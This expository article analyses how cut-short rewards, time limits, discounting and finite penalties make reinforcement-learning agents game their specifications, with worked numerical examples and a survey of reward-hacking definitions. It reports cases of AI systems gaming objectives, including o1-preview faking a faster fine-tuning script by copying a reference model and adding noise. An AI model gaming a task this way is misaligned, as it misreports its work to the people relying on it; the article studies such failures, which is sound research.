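# Reward truncation and horizon effects as sources of specification gaming in reinforcement learning

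## Returns, horizons and the ways a reward can be cut short

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go, steer simulated traffic and answer questions in plain language. The rewards represent what the designers want, but only in a form that a computer can add up. Designers stop each attempt after a set time because they cannot wait for ever for a total, and they pick a large penalty because they cannot enter an infinite one. They also shrink extreme rewards to keep training stable, and give distant rewards less weight than near ones.

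Each of these cuts makes the training objective differ somewhat from the intended one. Many are harmless, but others change which behaviour scores best, and a program that optimises well will then settle on behaviour that scores best only because of the cut. Distinguishing harmless cuts from harmful ones requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### A racing car as an example

In a simulated car race, the agent is the program that drives the car. The state is everything that affects what happens next, which here means the car's position, speed and tyre wear. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. For simplicity, the agent in this example has only two policies to choose from, and the numbers are illustrative. Steady driving earns a reward of 10 points per lap and can continue forever. Hard driving earns 12 points per lap, but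 it ruins the tyres in three laps and ends in a crash on the fourth, after which the agent earns nothing more.

The return is the sum of the rewards, usually discounted, that training tries to maximise. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With laps as steps and a discount factor of 0.9, steady driving has a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, while hard driving has a return of 12 + 10.8 + 9.72 = 32.52. Suppose these two figures express what the designers want, a car that keeps going. The horizon is how far ahead rewards count towards the return. Here, rewards count for gradually less the further away they are, with no sharp cutoff, so a lap forty laps away counts for about 1.5 per cent of its points.

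The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. An agent in training does not know this value, so it uses an estimate that improves with experience. After three steady laps, for example, the agent has collected 27.1 discounted points. It estimates the value of the state it has reached at 100 points, which is 72.9 when discounted over three laps. Adding the two gives 100 again. Using an estimate in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping.

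An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library that gives training programs a standard interface to simulated tasks, uses a car race to distinguish two ways an episode can end. Termination happens when the agent reaches an end state in the task itself, such as a win or a crash. No reward can follow, so the value after termination is zero. Episode truncation happens when the run reaches an outside limit, which in Gymnasium is a number of steps. The agent could have gone on earning reward, so the learner should bootstrap from the last state. OpenAI Gym, the library from which Gymnasium grew, did not clearly distinguish the two.

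Treating the car's stop after three laps as a termination gives steady driving a score of 27.1 and hard driving 32.52, so the agent learns to drive hard. Treating the same stop as a truncation brings steady driving back up to 100 but leaves hard driving at 32.52, because a car on ruined tyres has a value of zero. This assumes that the learner estimates that value accurately. Episodes that always stop after three laps never include the crash, so the learner would have to learn about ruined tyres another way, such as from episodes that start with them.

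Neither treatment is right for every task. If the race is three laps long, a crash just past the finishing line will never happen, and Towers and colleagues count driving for exactly that distance as correct. The same behaviour is a mistake caused by the time limit if the three laps are a sample of a much longer drive.

### Five kinds of cut

A time limit is only one way to shorten a reward. The cuts fall roughly into five kinds.

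- A finite stand-in replaces a value that the designers regard as infinite or overriding. If they think no score could justify hitting a track marshal, they still have to enter a number, say −1,000, and enough points elsewhere will outweigh it.
- A bound on reward size (reward truncation) replaces a reward by a clipped or capped version, as programmers commonly do with scores in Atari games. A cap of 10 points per lap happens to do the racing car no harm: hard driving falls to 27.1 and steady driving stays at 100.
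- A stop in time (episode truncation) removes everything after a limit. Three laps favour hard driving. With four laps, and no bootstrapping, steady driving wins by 34.39 to 32.52.
- A discount factor or a limited search depth plays down the far future or leaves it out. Lower the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 and hard driving wins by 21 to 20; the two break even at about 0.55. A planner that looks three laps ahead and no further makes the same error as the three-lap limit.
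- A judgement made too early fixes the reward before the consequences are known. A judge who marks the car on its first lap gives hard driving 12 and steady driving 10. The crash still takes place, but it never enters the score.

A discount factor cuts the reward short when designers choose it to make training easier but would themselves give the future more weight. If they really do care less about later rewards, they lose nothing by discounting them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat the discount factor as part of the environment, like the transition rules.

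Cuts also interact. With both the 10-point cap and the three-lap limit in place, hard and steady driving each score 27.1. The cap removes the advantage of hard driving and the limit removes the advantage of steady driving, so the objective no longer favors either.

### Specification gaming and the ranking test

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing the block was hard, so the agent earned the reward by flipping it over, which put the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification for such cases, not the learning algorithm. A better algorithm makes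 the problem worse because it can find intricate solutions that a poorer one would miss.

The definition can be applied to a cut by comparing how the cut objective and the intended objective rank the available behaviours. A cut is harmless if the behaviour it ranks best is also best under the intended objective. It is exploitable if the agent can reach a ranking reversal, meaning that training can move it from one behaviour to another that is better under the cut objective but worse under the intended one. By this test, the three-lap limit without bootstrapping is exploitable, and the cap on points is harmless on its own.

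A third policy shows why "reach" belongs in the test. Suppose slow driving earns 8 points per lap forever, for an intended return of 80. With a four-lap limit, the scores are 34.39 for steady driving, 32.52 for hard and 27.51 for slow. Steady driving still scores highest, as it should, so the cut is harmless if the agent is a strong optimiser that finds the best policy. But hard driving now scores above slow driving, which reverses their intended order, and a weak optimiser can exploit this. If it starts with slow driving and happens to try hard driving next, its score rises by 5 points while its intended return drops from 80 to 32.52, and it may get stuck there.

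Comparing whole rankings also makes it easier to express what the designers intend. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid world with one goal square and one fire square. The instruction "reach the goal quickly" identifies the best behaviour, but it leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start. They therefore allow a task to be an ordering of policies, and they prove that the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the present state and action, cannot express some orderings. One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction", where any direction is acceptable. The ranking test still works in such cases because it needs only an ordering of behaviours to represent what the designers intend.

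### The formal version, and where it stops

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the comparison a mathematical form. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

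J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, they are unhackable. The definition covers every pair of policies, including bad ones, because training often stops before reaching the best policy and nobody can predict the path it takes.

Their main result is that, on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

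The argument is easiest to follow for agents that can choose between policies by tossing a weighted coin once, at the start. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then one policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. As the coin's weight on the best policy grows, the expected return rises steadily from worst to best. Any other policy has the same return as the mixture with some weight α under the first reward and some weight β under the second. If α and β differed, a mixture with a weight halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which unhackability rules out. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion, with a longer proof, for agents that react only to the present state. The conclusion also holds when the comparison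 is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

For reward truncation, this means that a cap that changes the order of the policies without erasing every difference must reverse the order of some pair of stochastic policies. For a finite set of policies, there is always some unhackable partner, meaning another reward that causes no reversals. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the designers reward 1 point for each, which is equivalent to a cap at 1. No reversal occurs. If the third room is instead worth 3 points, the capped reward ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the third, by 2 points to 1, although their true values are 2.5 and 3. Cleaning all three rooms is still best under both rewards, so the reversal matters only if the robot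 cannot clean them all or does not learn to.

The theorem applies less directly to horizons. Skalse and colleagues hold the environment fixed, including the discount factor, and change only the reward. Each return is then the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy collects it, and these counts are the same for both returns. Capping a reward does not change the counts, but changing the horizon does. For example, steady driving makes 10 discounted laps with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 2.71 if a three-lap limit is added, or 2 if the discount factor falls to 0.5 instead. The definition of a reversal still applies because it only compares two orders, but the proof does not apply as it stands.

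Adding a clock to the state and setting every reward after the limit to zero turns a time limit into a changed reward in an unchanged environment. This repair is only partial, because a changed discount factor would need a clock that runs forever, and so infinitely many states, whereas the theorem assumes a finite number.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, and they add that a hackable proxy (a reward used in place of the true one) is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The reversal in how the two rewards rank policies may be tiny, or it may involve behaviour that training would never find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical, repeats the point about strictness, and applies the definition to a set of two policies, the one that is optimal for the proxy and a reference policy.

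*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) goes further and replaces the definition. It counts a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, such as an ordinary model of human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true return below what the base policy achieved. This gives practitioners a threshold they can use, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking then depends on the choice of base policy. This definition also compares two rewards under a single discount factor. Still, the threshold extends fairly naturally to horizon cuts. If a car's base policy is to drive slowly, for an intended return of 80, and training makes it drive hard for a return of 32.52, the trained policy falls below the threshold.

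### Gaming, poor learning and wrong goals

Bad behaviour after training is not always gaming, because the agent may have failed to optimise its objective. Identical hard driving can have either cause. If the discount factor is 0.5, driving hard is optimal under the specified objective, but the objective is wrong. If the discount factor is 0.9 and no limit applies, a car that still drives hard has learned badly, and a better algorithm would fix the problem.

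Some Atari agents are hard to classify as either learning errors or specification gaming. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists, among earlier cases of reward hacking, three games (Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist) in which an agent repeatedly looped through a sub-optimal course that paid a small reward. The looping is gaming if a discount or a clip in the training objective makes it worth more than proper play, and a learning error if it is sub-optimal under that objective. Deciding which requires a calculation with the exact training objective, since the game score alone is not enough.

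Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which an agent receives correct feedback in training but still competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the specification is incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded only for collecting a coin but learns to run to the end of the level, where it had always received the reward in training. The paper also notes that specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation can occur together.

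In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy a monster on contact but earn no points. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so gathering shields makes sense. Later in the long episodes, when the monsters had often all been destroyed, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

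The short episodes caused the trouble, but the ranking test suggests that this was not gaming of a time limit, which requires that the bad behaviour score better because of the cut. Within 25 steps, "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while monsters are about" lead to much the same behaviour and hence much the same score. The limit produced something close to a tie, as the cap and the limit together did for the racing car, and the learner's own tendencies determined the rest. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so the case would seem to qualify as gaming under their definition. Longer episodes may cure either problem, so a successful fix would not show which one was present.

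### The dispute over "reward hacking"

Writers often use "reward hacking" to mean specification gaming, but usage is inconsistent. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates the two, then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking.

A more substantial disagreement is about which objective the behaviour games. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the training reward scores it highly, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task described to it in words, whatever its training rewarded. When the evaluation organisation METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did, the model's final script copied the reference model and added random noise to imitate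 the effect of fine-tuning. This is task gaming, but the transcript alone does not show whether any training reward had encouraged it. Conversely, a model can learn to flatter because its training reward favours flattery, without cheating on any stated task.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a training reward. That seems sensible, and this sense is the relevant one here because cuts to a reward are features of a training objective. "Specification gaming" is still the safer name, since its definition explicitly includes both a literal objective and an intended one.

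### An early classification

Little systematic work on specification gaming existed when Pan and colleagues published their study in 2022. They built nine faulty rewards across four simulated settings (traffic, a response to COVID, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and sorted the faults into three types. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with an ontological error uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A reward with an error of scope measures the right thing over too small a domain, such as too short a time or too small a space.

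Finite stand-ins and bounds on reward size are misweighting errors, because the crash and the lap points both still count, but in the wrong proportion. Time limits, limited search depth and discounting are scope errors, although discounting is also close to misweighting, since it shrinks future rewards instead of removing them. Early judgement is harder to classify, because it is a scope error if the judge looks at the right thing too soon, but closer to an ontological error if the judge scores how promising a result looks.

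The true reward fell in five of the nine cases: one of four misweightings, three of four ontological errors, and the single error of scope. In four of the five, it fell suddenly once the agent's network passed a certain size. In the traffic setting, larger networks raised the average speed by stopping cars on the slip road from joining the motorway. Most of the faulty rewards correlated positively with the true one, some of them strongly, but the true reward sometimes fell anyway. This is relevant to objectives that are cut short, because they usually track the intended objective closely too.

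The tally depends partly on what Pan and colleagues varied. It lists an Atari reward with too small a penalty for jerky movement as harmless, but when they trained for longer under what appears to be the same reward, the true return rose and then fell. None of the nine rewards was truncated in time, and the only error of scope was spatial, in a reward that monitored speed only near the junction.

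## Finite numbers in place of infinite rewards and penalties

Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) substituted finite numbers for infinite ones when they used reinforcement learning to plan chemotherapy for simulated cancer patients. They scored a patient's death at −60, a cure at 15, and changes in the patient's wellness and tumour size at 5, 0 or −5. They penalised death heavily because most phase III (large, late-stage) trials judge a treatment mainly by overall survival.

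The simulation tracks tumour size and toxicity, meaning the harm the drug does to the patient. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and both a large tumour and high toxicity make death more likely. The agent picks a dose between 0 and 1 for each of six months, and its return is the undiscounted sum of the monthly rewards. Zhao and colleagues trained it on the records of 1,000 simulated patients who had received random doses. They compared its plans with ten constant doses, using 200 new patients for each. Some constant doses led to lower toxicity or smaller tumours, but the learned plans gave the lowest total of toxicity and tumour size and the highest chance of survival.

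Nothing in these results suggests that using −60 led to poor treatment plans. But Zhao and colleagues report no results for other values and say it is unclear how changing the rewards would affect the plans.

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, use the −60 to illustrate one of four difficulties in designing rewards. They argue that a patient's death should be avoided no matter what, but that the standard algorithms don't work with an infinite penalty, so designers have to choose "arbitrary, finite values". Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) had already made much the same complaint in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They add that Zhao and colleagues noticed that the numbers strongly influenced the results, which is a stronger claim than Zhao and colleagues make in the original paper.

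Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried to do without the number. They took over the cancer simulation with four possible doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) and replaced the rewards with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

- A course that the patient survives beats one that the patient does not.
- If the patient dies in both, neither is better.
- If the patient survives both, one course beats the other only if it does at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and better on one of them.

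To compare two doses for a patient in a given state, they simulated ten pairs of treatments, with a different dose for each treatment in a pair, and recorded a preference if one dose gave the better result significantly more often. The agent learned to rank the doses in each state from these preferences.

On 200 new patients, no random mixture of the constant doses could match the learned policy on both toxicity and tumour size. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, and Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. They compared it only with the four constant doses and a policy that picked doses at random, not with an agent trained on the −60 penalty for death. The experiment therefore shows that a program can plan treatment without a number for death, but not that using the number led to worse treatment.

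### What risk a penalty permits

A short calculation gives a better idea of what −60 means. Suppose a safe option has a return of 0. A risky option gains b points if all goes well and loses P points in a disaster, which has probability p. The expected return of the risky option is

(1 − p)b − pP,

and this is above zero whenever

p < b / (b + P).

An agent that maximises expected return will accept any risk below this threshold. With b = 1 and P = 60, the threshold is 1/61, so the agent accepts up to about a 1.6 per cent chance of killing the patient to gain one point. To gain the 15 points of a cure, it accepts up to 15/75, or 20 per cent.

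Whether a 20 per cent risk is too high is a medical question, and it may not be for a patient with a deadly cancer. The 1.6 per cent risk is harder to defend if one point stands for something minor. By choosing −60, the designers took a position on acceptable risk, whether or not they thought of it that way.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of P to b, so a large penalty is not necessarily a strict one. Cockrell, Larie and An (2022), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, trained an agent to treat simulated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by raising or lowering six of the immune system's signalling molecules. Death scored −1,000 and recovery 1,000. This looks far harsher than −60, but the threshold is 1,000/2,000, so the agent will accept up to a 50 per cent risk of death for a recovery, compared with 20 per cent in the cancer simulation. (This ignores the smaller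 rewards for reducing damage along the way, and a factor of 0.999 per step that Cockrell and colleagues included to favour quick healing and late death.)

In the sepsis experiment, treatment raised the share of patients who recovered from 61 to 90 per cent, but it also left some patients alive and still sick at the 21-day limit, a third outcome that never occurred without treatment. Such a run earns neither the final reward for recovery nor the one for death, so its score falls halfway between them. The agent should therefore risk the life of a stable but sick patient whenever the chance of recovery is better than even. Cockrell and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising the agent for prolonging life, and the scoring does rank survival above death, but a doctor might well want better odds before taking that risk.

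If a disaster also ends the episode, the agent loses the reward it expected to earn afterwards, as well as incurring the penalty. If V is that expected reward, the threshold becomes b / (b + P + V). With illustrative values of b = 1, P = 60 and V = 100, it falls from 1.6 to 0.6 per cent. If the agent instead expects to lose 30 points by carrying on, V is −30 and the threshold rises to 3.2 per cent. A reward for finishing a task needs a similar calculation, since it must exceed anything the agent could collect by repeating the same actions instead of finishing.

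Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. An agent that takes a 1.6 per cent risk of disaster 43 times has about an even chance of causing at least one.

### Checking the number against human judgement

The same calculation can serve as a test of a reward someone has already written. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies it to self-driving cars, using three outcomes: a crash, a car that stays idle, and a trip that reaches its destination. Everyone should rank them in that order. The question is how likely a successful trip must be for the gamble of driving to be exactly as good as staying idle. Writing G for the return of each outcome and p for the probability of success, the answer satisfies

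G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

The paper converts this p into kilometres per collision, which people can compare with the risk they would tolerate. One of the options should be an outcome the designers can get for certain, usually by doing nothing, so the idle car is a good choice.

Suppose idling scores 0, a successful trip of 10 km scores 1, and a crash scores −60. The break-even risk is one crash in 61 trips, or roughly one every 610 km. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 km a year would crash about twenty times. Lowering the break-even risk to one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of 99,999.

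Checking only the order of outcomes would miss this error, since −60 is below 0, which is below 1. Comparing break-even points revealed problems in two published driving rewards that had passed a simpler test based on crashing and idling.

This test assumes that some risk, however small, is tolerable, which seems right for driving. People who say that safety comes first still drive to work, and a manufacturer who put avoiding collisions above everything else would never let the car drive at all. In such cases, the intended penalty is finite, and the designers' mistake is to choose the wrong number. The problem is harder when they mean "at any cost" literally.

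### Why an infinite penalty fails

The driving test relies on the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. According to the axiom, if a rational agent prefers outcome C to B and B to A, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A with probability 1 − p.

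Finite returns always satisfy this condition, but an infinite penalty violates it. If A has a return of minus infinity, the gamble is worth minus infinity for every p below 1 and the value of C when p is 1, so it never equals the value of B.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that the axiom is essential. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, restate their theorem for reinforcement learning. An ordering of uncertain outcomes can come from an expected sum of real-valued rewards if and only if it meets four conditions:

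- It compares every pair of outcomes.
- It is transitive.
- Mixing the same third outcome into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better.
- It satisfies the continuity axiom.

If a designer would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, for a small gain, their preference ordering breaks the last condition, and no finite penalty can represent it exactly.

Assigning disaster a reward of minus infinity does not solve the problem either. Any policy with a nonzero probability of disaster then has an expected return of minus infinity, so a policy that kills 2 per cent of patients ties with one that kills 90 per cent. The penalty separates policies only if at least one carries no risk of disaster, and then the agent must choose such a policy no matter what else it gives up.

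In the version of the cancer simulation that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, no policy can rule out death, because the monthly rate of death is exp(−4 + tumour size + toxicity), which is always positive. Even with tumour size and toxicity both at zero, a patient has a 1.8 per cent chance of dying within the month. An infinite penalty for death would therefore give every treatment plan the same return, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a good plan to a bad one.

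The goal itself may still be coherent. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an ordering with an "unacceptable risk" that violates the continuity axiom but still has a best policy. Outcomes with no chance of the unacceptable event come first, ranked by expected utility, followed by the rest, ranked only by how likely the event is. More generally, they prove that a best policy exists whenever the ordering compares every pair of outcomes, is transitive, and satisfies a weaker version of the mixing condition. Their proof covers tasks with a fixed time horizon and finitely many observations and actions, and assumes the agent can use its whole history.

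This ordering avoids the tie, but every plan in the cancer simulation carries some risk of death, so the agent would rank plans by death rate alone. It would ignore toxicity and tumour size except where they affect survival, even between two plans whose death rates differ by one in a billion.

### The Archimedean trap

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real numbers are unsuitable as rewards for some tasks, even when no chance is involved. His argument starts from what he calls the generalised Archimedean property of the real numbers. Let r be a positive number, and call x "significantly less" than y if x is at least r smaller. If each number in an endless sequence is significantly less than the next, the sequence eventually exceeds any given real number. Otherwise it would have a least upper bound, z. Some member of the sequence would be greater than z − r, and the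 next, at least r larger, would be greater than z, a contradiction.

Alexander then applies the idea to things that are not numbers, such as songs or surgical procedures, comparing them only by whether one is significantly worse than another. A reward measures them accurately if there is a single gap r such that one thing is significantly worse than another exactly when its reward is at least r lower. His Proposition 5 states that no real-valued reward can accurately measure a collection that contains an infinite sequence of items, each significantly better than the one before, and another item significantly better than all of them. The rewards in the sequence would have to rise by at least r each time, so they would eventually exceed the reward of that better item.

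The argument also requires a task with such a ladder of outcomes. Alexander suggests a robotic surgeon that could carry out an endless series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the last, but all significantly better than killing the patient. For readers who doubt this example, he offers a mathematical one, in which an agent writes down theories of arithmetic and earns more reward for stronger ones. There is an endless series of theories in which each can prove that the one before it is consistent, and a further theory can prove that all of them together are consistent. Alexander adds the premise that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to attempt such a task, and concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to AGI.

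The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. Real numbers can still put the surgeon's procedures in the right order. The first could score −30, the second −45, the third −52.5 and so on, halving the distance to −60 each time, with death at −60. But the gaps between scores inevitably shrink. The tenth procedure would score about −59.94, so its reward would be almost the same as the reward for killing the patient, and a small error in estimating returns could reverse their order. Alexander himself notes that the measurements must show diminishing returns of this kind.

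An actual hospital has a finite list of procedures, and real numbers can accurately measure any finite ranked list. The difficulty in representing "at any cost" then comes from chance and the continuity axiom, not from an infinite ranking. The step to AGI is even weaker, because an agent could understand and attempt the theory-writing task even if its rewards measured the results imperfectly.

### The two-button example

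Alexander gives his most useful example in reply to the objection that a very large number can stand in for an infinite reward. An agent has a red button and a blue button. Every press of the red button earns 1 point. The blue button gives an infinite reward on every press whose number is a power of two (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on) and nothing on its other presses. The agent should keep pressing blue, because another infinite reward is always worth more than the points it could earn from the red button in the meantime.

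If a reward of 1,000,000 replaces the infinite one, blue becomes less worthwhile over time, because each wait for the reward is twice as long as the one before. After press number 2^19, the agent must press blue 524,288 more times to earn its next million. Red would earn only 524,288 points in that time, so blue is still better. After press number 2^20, the next million takes 1,048,576 presses. The same number of presses on red would earn 1,048,576 points, so the agent switches to red and stays there.

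The switch reverses the ranking, and a strong optimiser will find it. Discounting makes the switch happen much earlier. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing red for ever is worth 10 points, while a million points after 128 presses is worth about 1.5. The agent therefore still chooses blue when the wait is 64 presses, but chooses red when it is 128.

A critic could propose a stand-in that grows, such as a reward of 1,000,000 × 2^j on press number 2^j. Alexander replies that this amounts to writing the correct actions into the reward by hand, which is possible only because the environment is so simple. That is a fair objection to a reward that designers must tune at every stage, but the example also depends on an unlimited number of presses. If the designers know that the agent will make at most N presses, a fixed stand-in larger than N is enough, because no number of red presses within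 that limit can make up for losing one blue reward.

### When a large enough number works

The same reasoning extends to risky decisions. Let R be the expected total of a policy's ordinary rewards and q its probability of causing a disaster, so that its return is R − Pq. Suppose policy 1 is safer than policy 2 but earns less. Policy 1 has the higher return if

P > (R₂ − R₁) / (q₂ − q₁).

The difference in ordinary return between two policies can never exceed the full range of ordinary returns. With finitely many policies, the non-zero differences in disaster probability also have a smallest value. So if the penalty is larger than the range divided by that smallest difference, the safer policy always ranks higher, and equally safe policies are ranked by ordinary return. For example, if ordinary returns range over 100 points and the smallest difference is one in a million (both illustrative),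 any penalty above 100 / 0.000001 = 10^8 is large enough.

The critic is therefore right about finite decision problems. This does not contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the theorem covers every possible gamble, including ones with risks far smaller than any the agent faces.

Policies that choose actions at random bring those smaller risks back. Consider a policy that earns 100 points and takes a dangerous action so rarely that its risk of disaster is one in ten billion. With P = 10^8, that risk lowers its expected score by only 0.01 points, so it scores higher than doing nothing, which safely earns 0. A designer who literally meant "at any cost" would prefer doing nothing. If the number of states and actions is finite and the episode has a fixed length, the best policy is unaffected, because some policy without randomness is always among the best. A strong optimiser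 will therefore still find a policy the designer would accept. A weak one could stop at the slightly risky policy, but few people would regard a risk of one in ten billion as a serious failure.

To set a large enough penalty, the designer must know the smallest difference in risk. A program can calculate this difference in a small simulation, but nobody knows it in a hospital or on a road. If it is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the required penalty rises from 10^8 to 10^11.

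Even the right penalty may be hard to learn from. An agent whose policy has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster will probably see none in its first hundred thousand attempts, and until it sees one, even a huge penalty has no effect on its estimates. When a disaster occurs, the penalty outweighs all the other rewards in those estimates. After a million attempts, a simple average of the returns would still have a standard error of about 100 points, as large as the entire range of ordinary rewards. Very large penalties can also make small rewards disappear through rounding error.

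A penalty that is too large causes problems if the designers will accept some risk. Suppose that every trip by a self-driving car carries at least a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash. With a penalty of 10^8 for a fatal crash, the expected penalty is at least 100 points per trip, so a car that earns less than 100 points for arriving will never set off. Staying parked is correct if the designer wanted absolute safety, but it is another ranking reversal if the designer wanted a useful car and chose a large penalty as a precaution.

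### Putting one goal strictly before another

One alternative is a lexicographic ordering, which keeps safety and ordinary rewards as separate quantities. The agent first minimises the probability of disaster, then maximises ordinary return among the policies that tie. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an ordering with this kind of tie-breaking criterion still has a best policy, but that no reward function can express it because it violates the continuity axiom.

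Alexander gets a similar result by changing the number system. Among other candidates, he considers formal Laurent series, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small quantities of different sizes. If ω is one infinite unit, a death could score −ω. A plan with a 2 per cent risk of death and 50 ordinary points is then worth −0.02ω + 50, and one with a 90 per cent risk and 80 points is worth −0.9ω + 80. The comparison starts with the infinite parts, so the first plan ranks higher. For a single overriding penalty, this method is equivalent to the lexicographic ordering, and it avoids the tie that a plain minus infinity produces.

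Alexander thinks that Laurent series would handle the cancer case, but he proves that they still cannot measure every possible task. He also discusses two richer systems, the hyperreal and surreal numbers. He doubts that hyperreal rewards will ever be practical, because mathematicians can prove that the object used to construct the hyperreals exists but cannot give an example of one. He considers the surreals the most promising for AGI, though he hesitates to call them practical.

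A lexicographic ordering removes the need for a penalty, but the designers must still decide which goal comes first and when two policies count as tied. Exact ties are rare in practice. If one plan has a 10.40 per cent death rate and another 10.41 per cent, the agent must choose the first even if it makes every surviving patient far sicker. Designers can avoid this by treating death rates within, for example, half a percentage point of each other as equal, but that half point is as arbitrary as −60 was. This tolerance can also make the ordering inconsistent, since a plan at 10.0 per cent would tie with one at 10.4, and the plan at 10.4 would tie with one at 10.8, but the plans at 10.0 and 10.8 would not tie.

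### Setting a limit on risk

Another option is to set a maximum probability of disaster and let the agent maximise ordinary return within that limit. A probability is easier to discuss than the size of a penalty, because a doctor or regulator can judge whether a 2 per cent risk is acceptable without knowing the agent's other rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot can stay parked for 0 points and no risk, drive carefully for 60 points and a 1 per cent risk of injuring someone, or drive fast for 80 points and a 5 per cent risk. With a fixed penalty for injuring someone, the agent drives fast if the penalty is below 500, drives carefully if it is between 500 and 6,000, and stays parked if it is higher. A designer who wanted to keep the risk below 2 per cent would need to know the returns to choose a penalty in the right interval, but could set a 2 per cent limit directly without knowing them.

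But an agent that only has to respect the limit has no reason to stay well below it. If it may mix the two ways of driving, it will drive fast on a quarter of its trips, for an average of 65 points and a risk of exactly 2 per cent. It would still drive fast that often if doing so earned only 60.1 points, because a limit, unlike a penalty, doesn't reduce the agent's reward for risks below the limit.

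The designers also have to choose what the limit applies to. At a 2 per cent risk of injury per trip, the robot will more likely than not have injured someone after 35 trips. The limit has to be achievable, too. In the cancer simulation, every plan carries some risk, so a limit of zero would rule out every plan.

### Comparing whole courses of treatment

An algorithm that learns from preferences between whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions, can still reduce those preferences to finite numbers. In the experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues, a treatment that the patient survived was always preferred to one in which the patient died, but this priority held only within a single pair of treatments. To choose between doses, the algorithm counted how many of the ten pairs each dose had won, so losing a pair because the patient died counted no more than losing one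 because the tumour was slightly larger.

Suppose dose A wins nine of the ten pairs because it leaves patients with smaller tumours and less toxicity. In the tenth pair, the patient dies under dose A and survives under dose B. A score of nine to one is statistically significant, so the algorithm records a preference for dose A despite the death. In this invented case, the rule for counting votes determines the acceptable risk of death as a side effect. The formal framework in the same paper uses a stricter rule, under which one policy beats another only if, for every possible trajectory, it is at least as likely as the other to produce a trajectory that good or better. Neither dose would win under that rule, and the agent would need some other way to choose.

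Wirth and colleagues identify a similar gap across the field. When preferences conflict, a learner needs weights to decide which matter most, and preferences about high-risk trajectories may deserve extra weight to prevent major accidents. They found that all the available methods weighted preferences equally.

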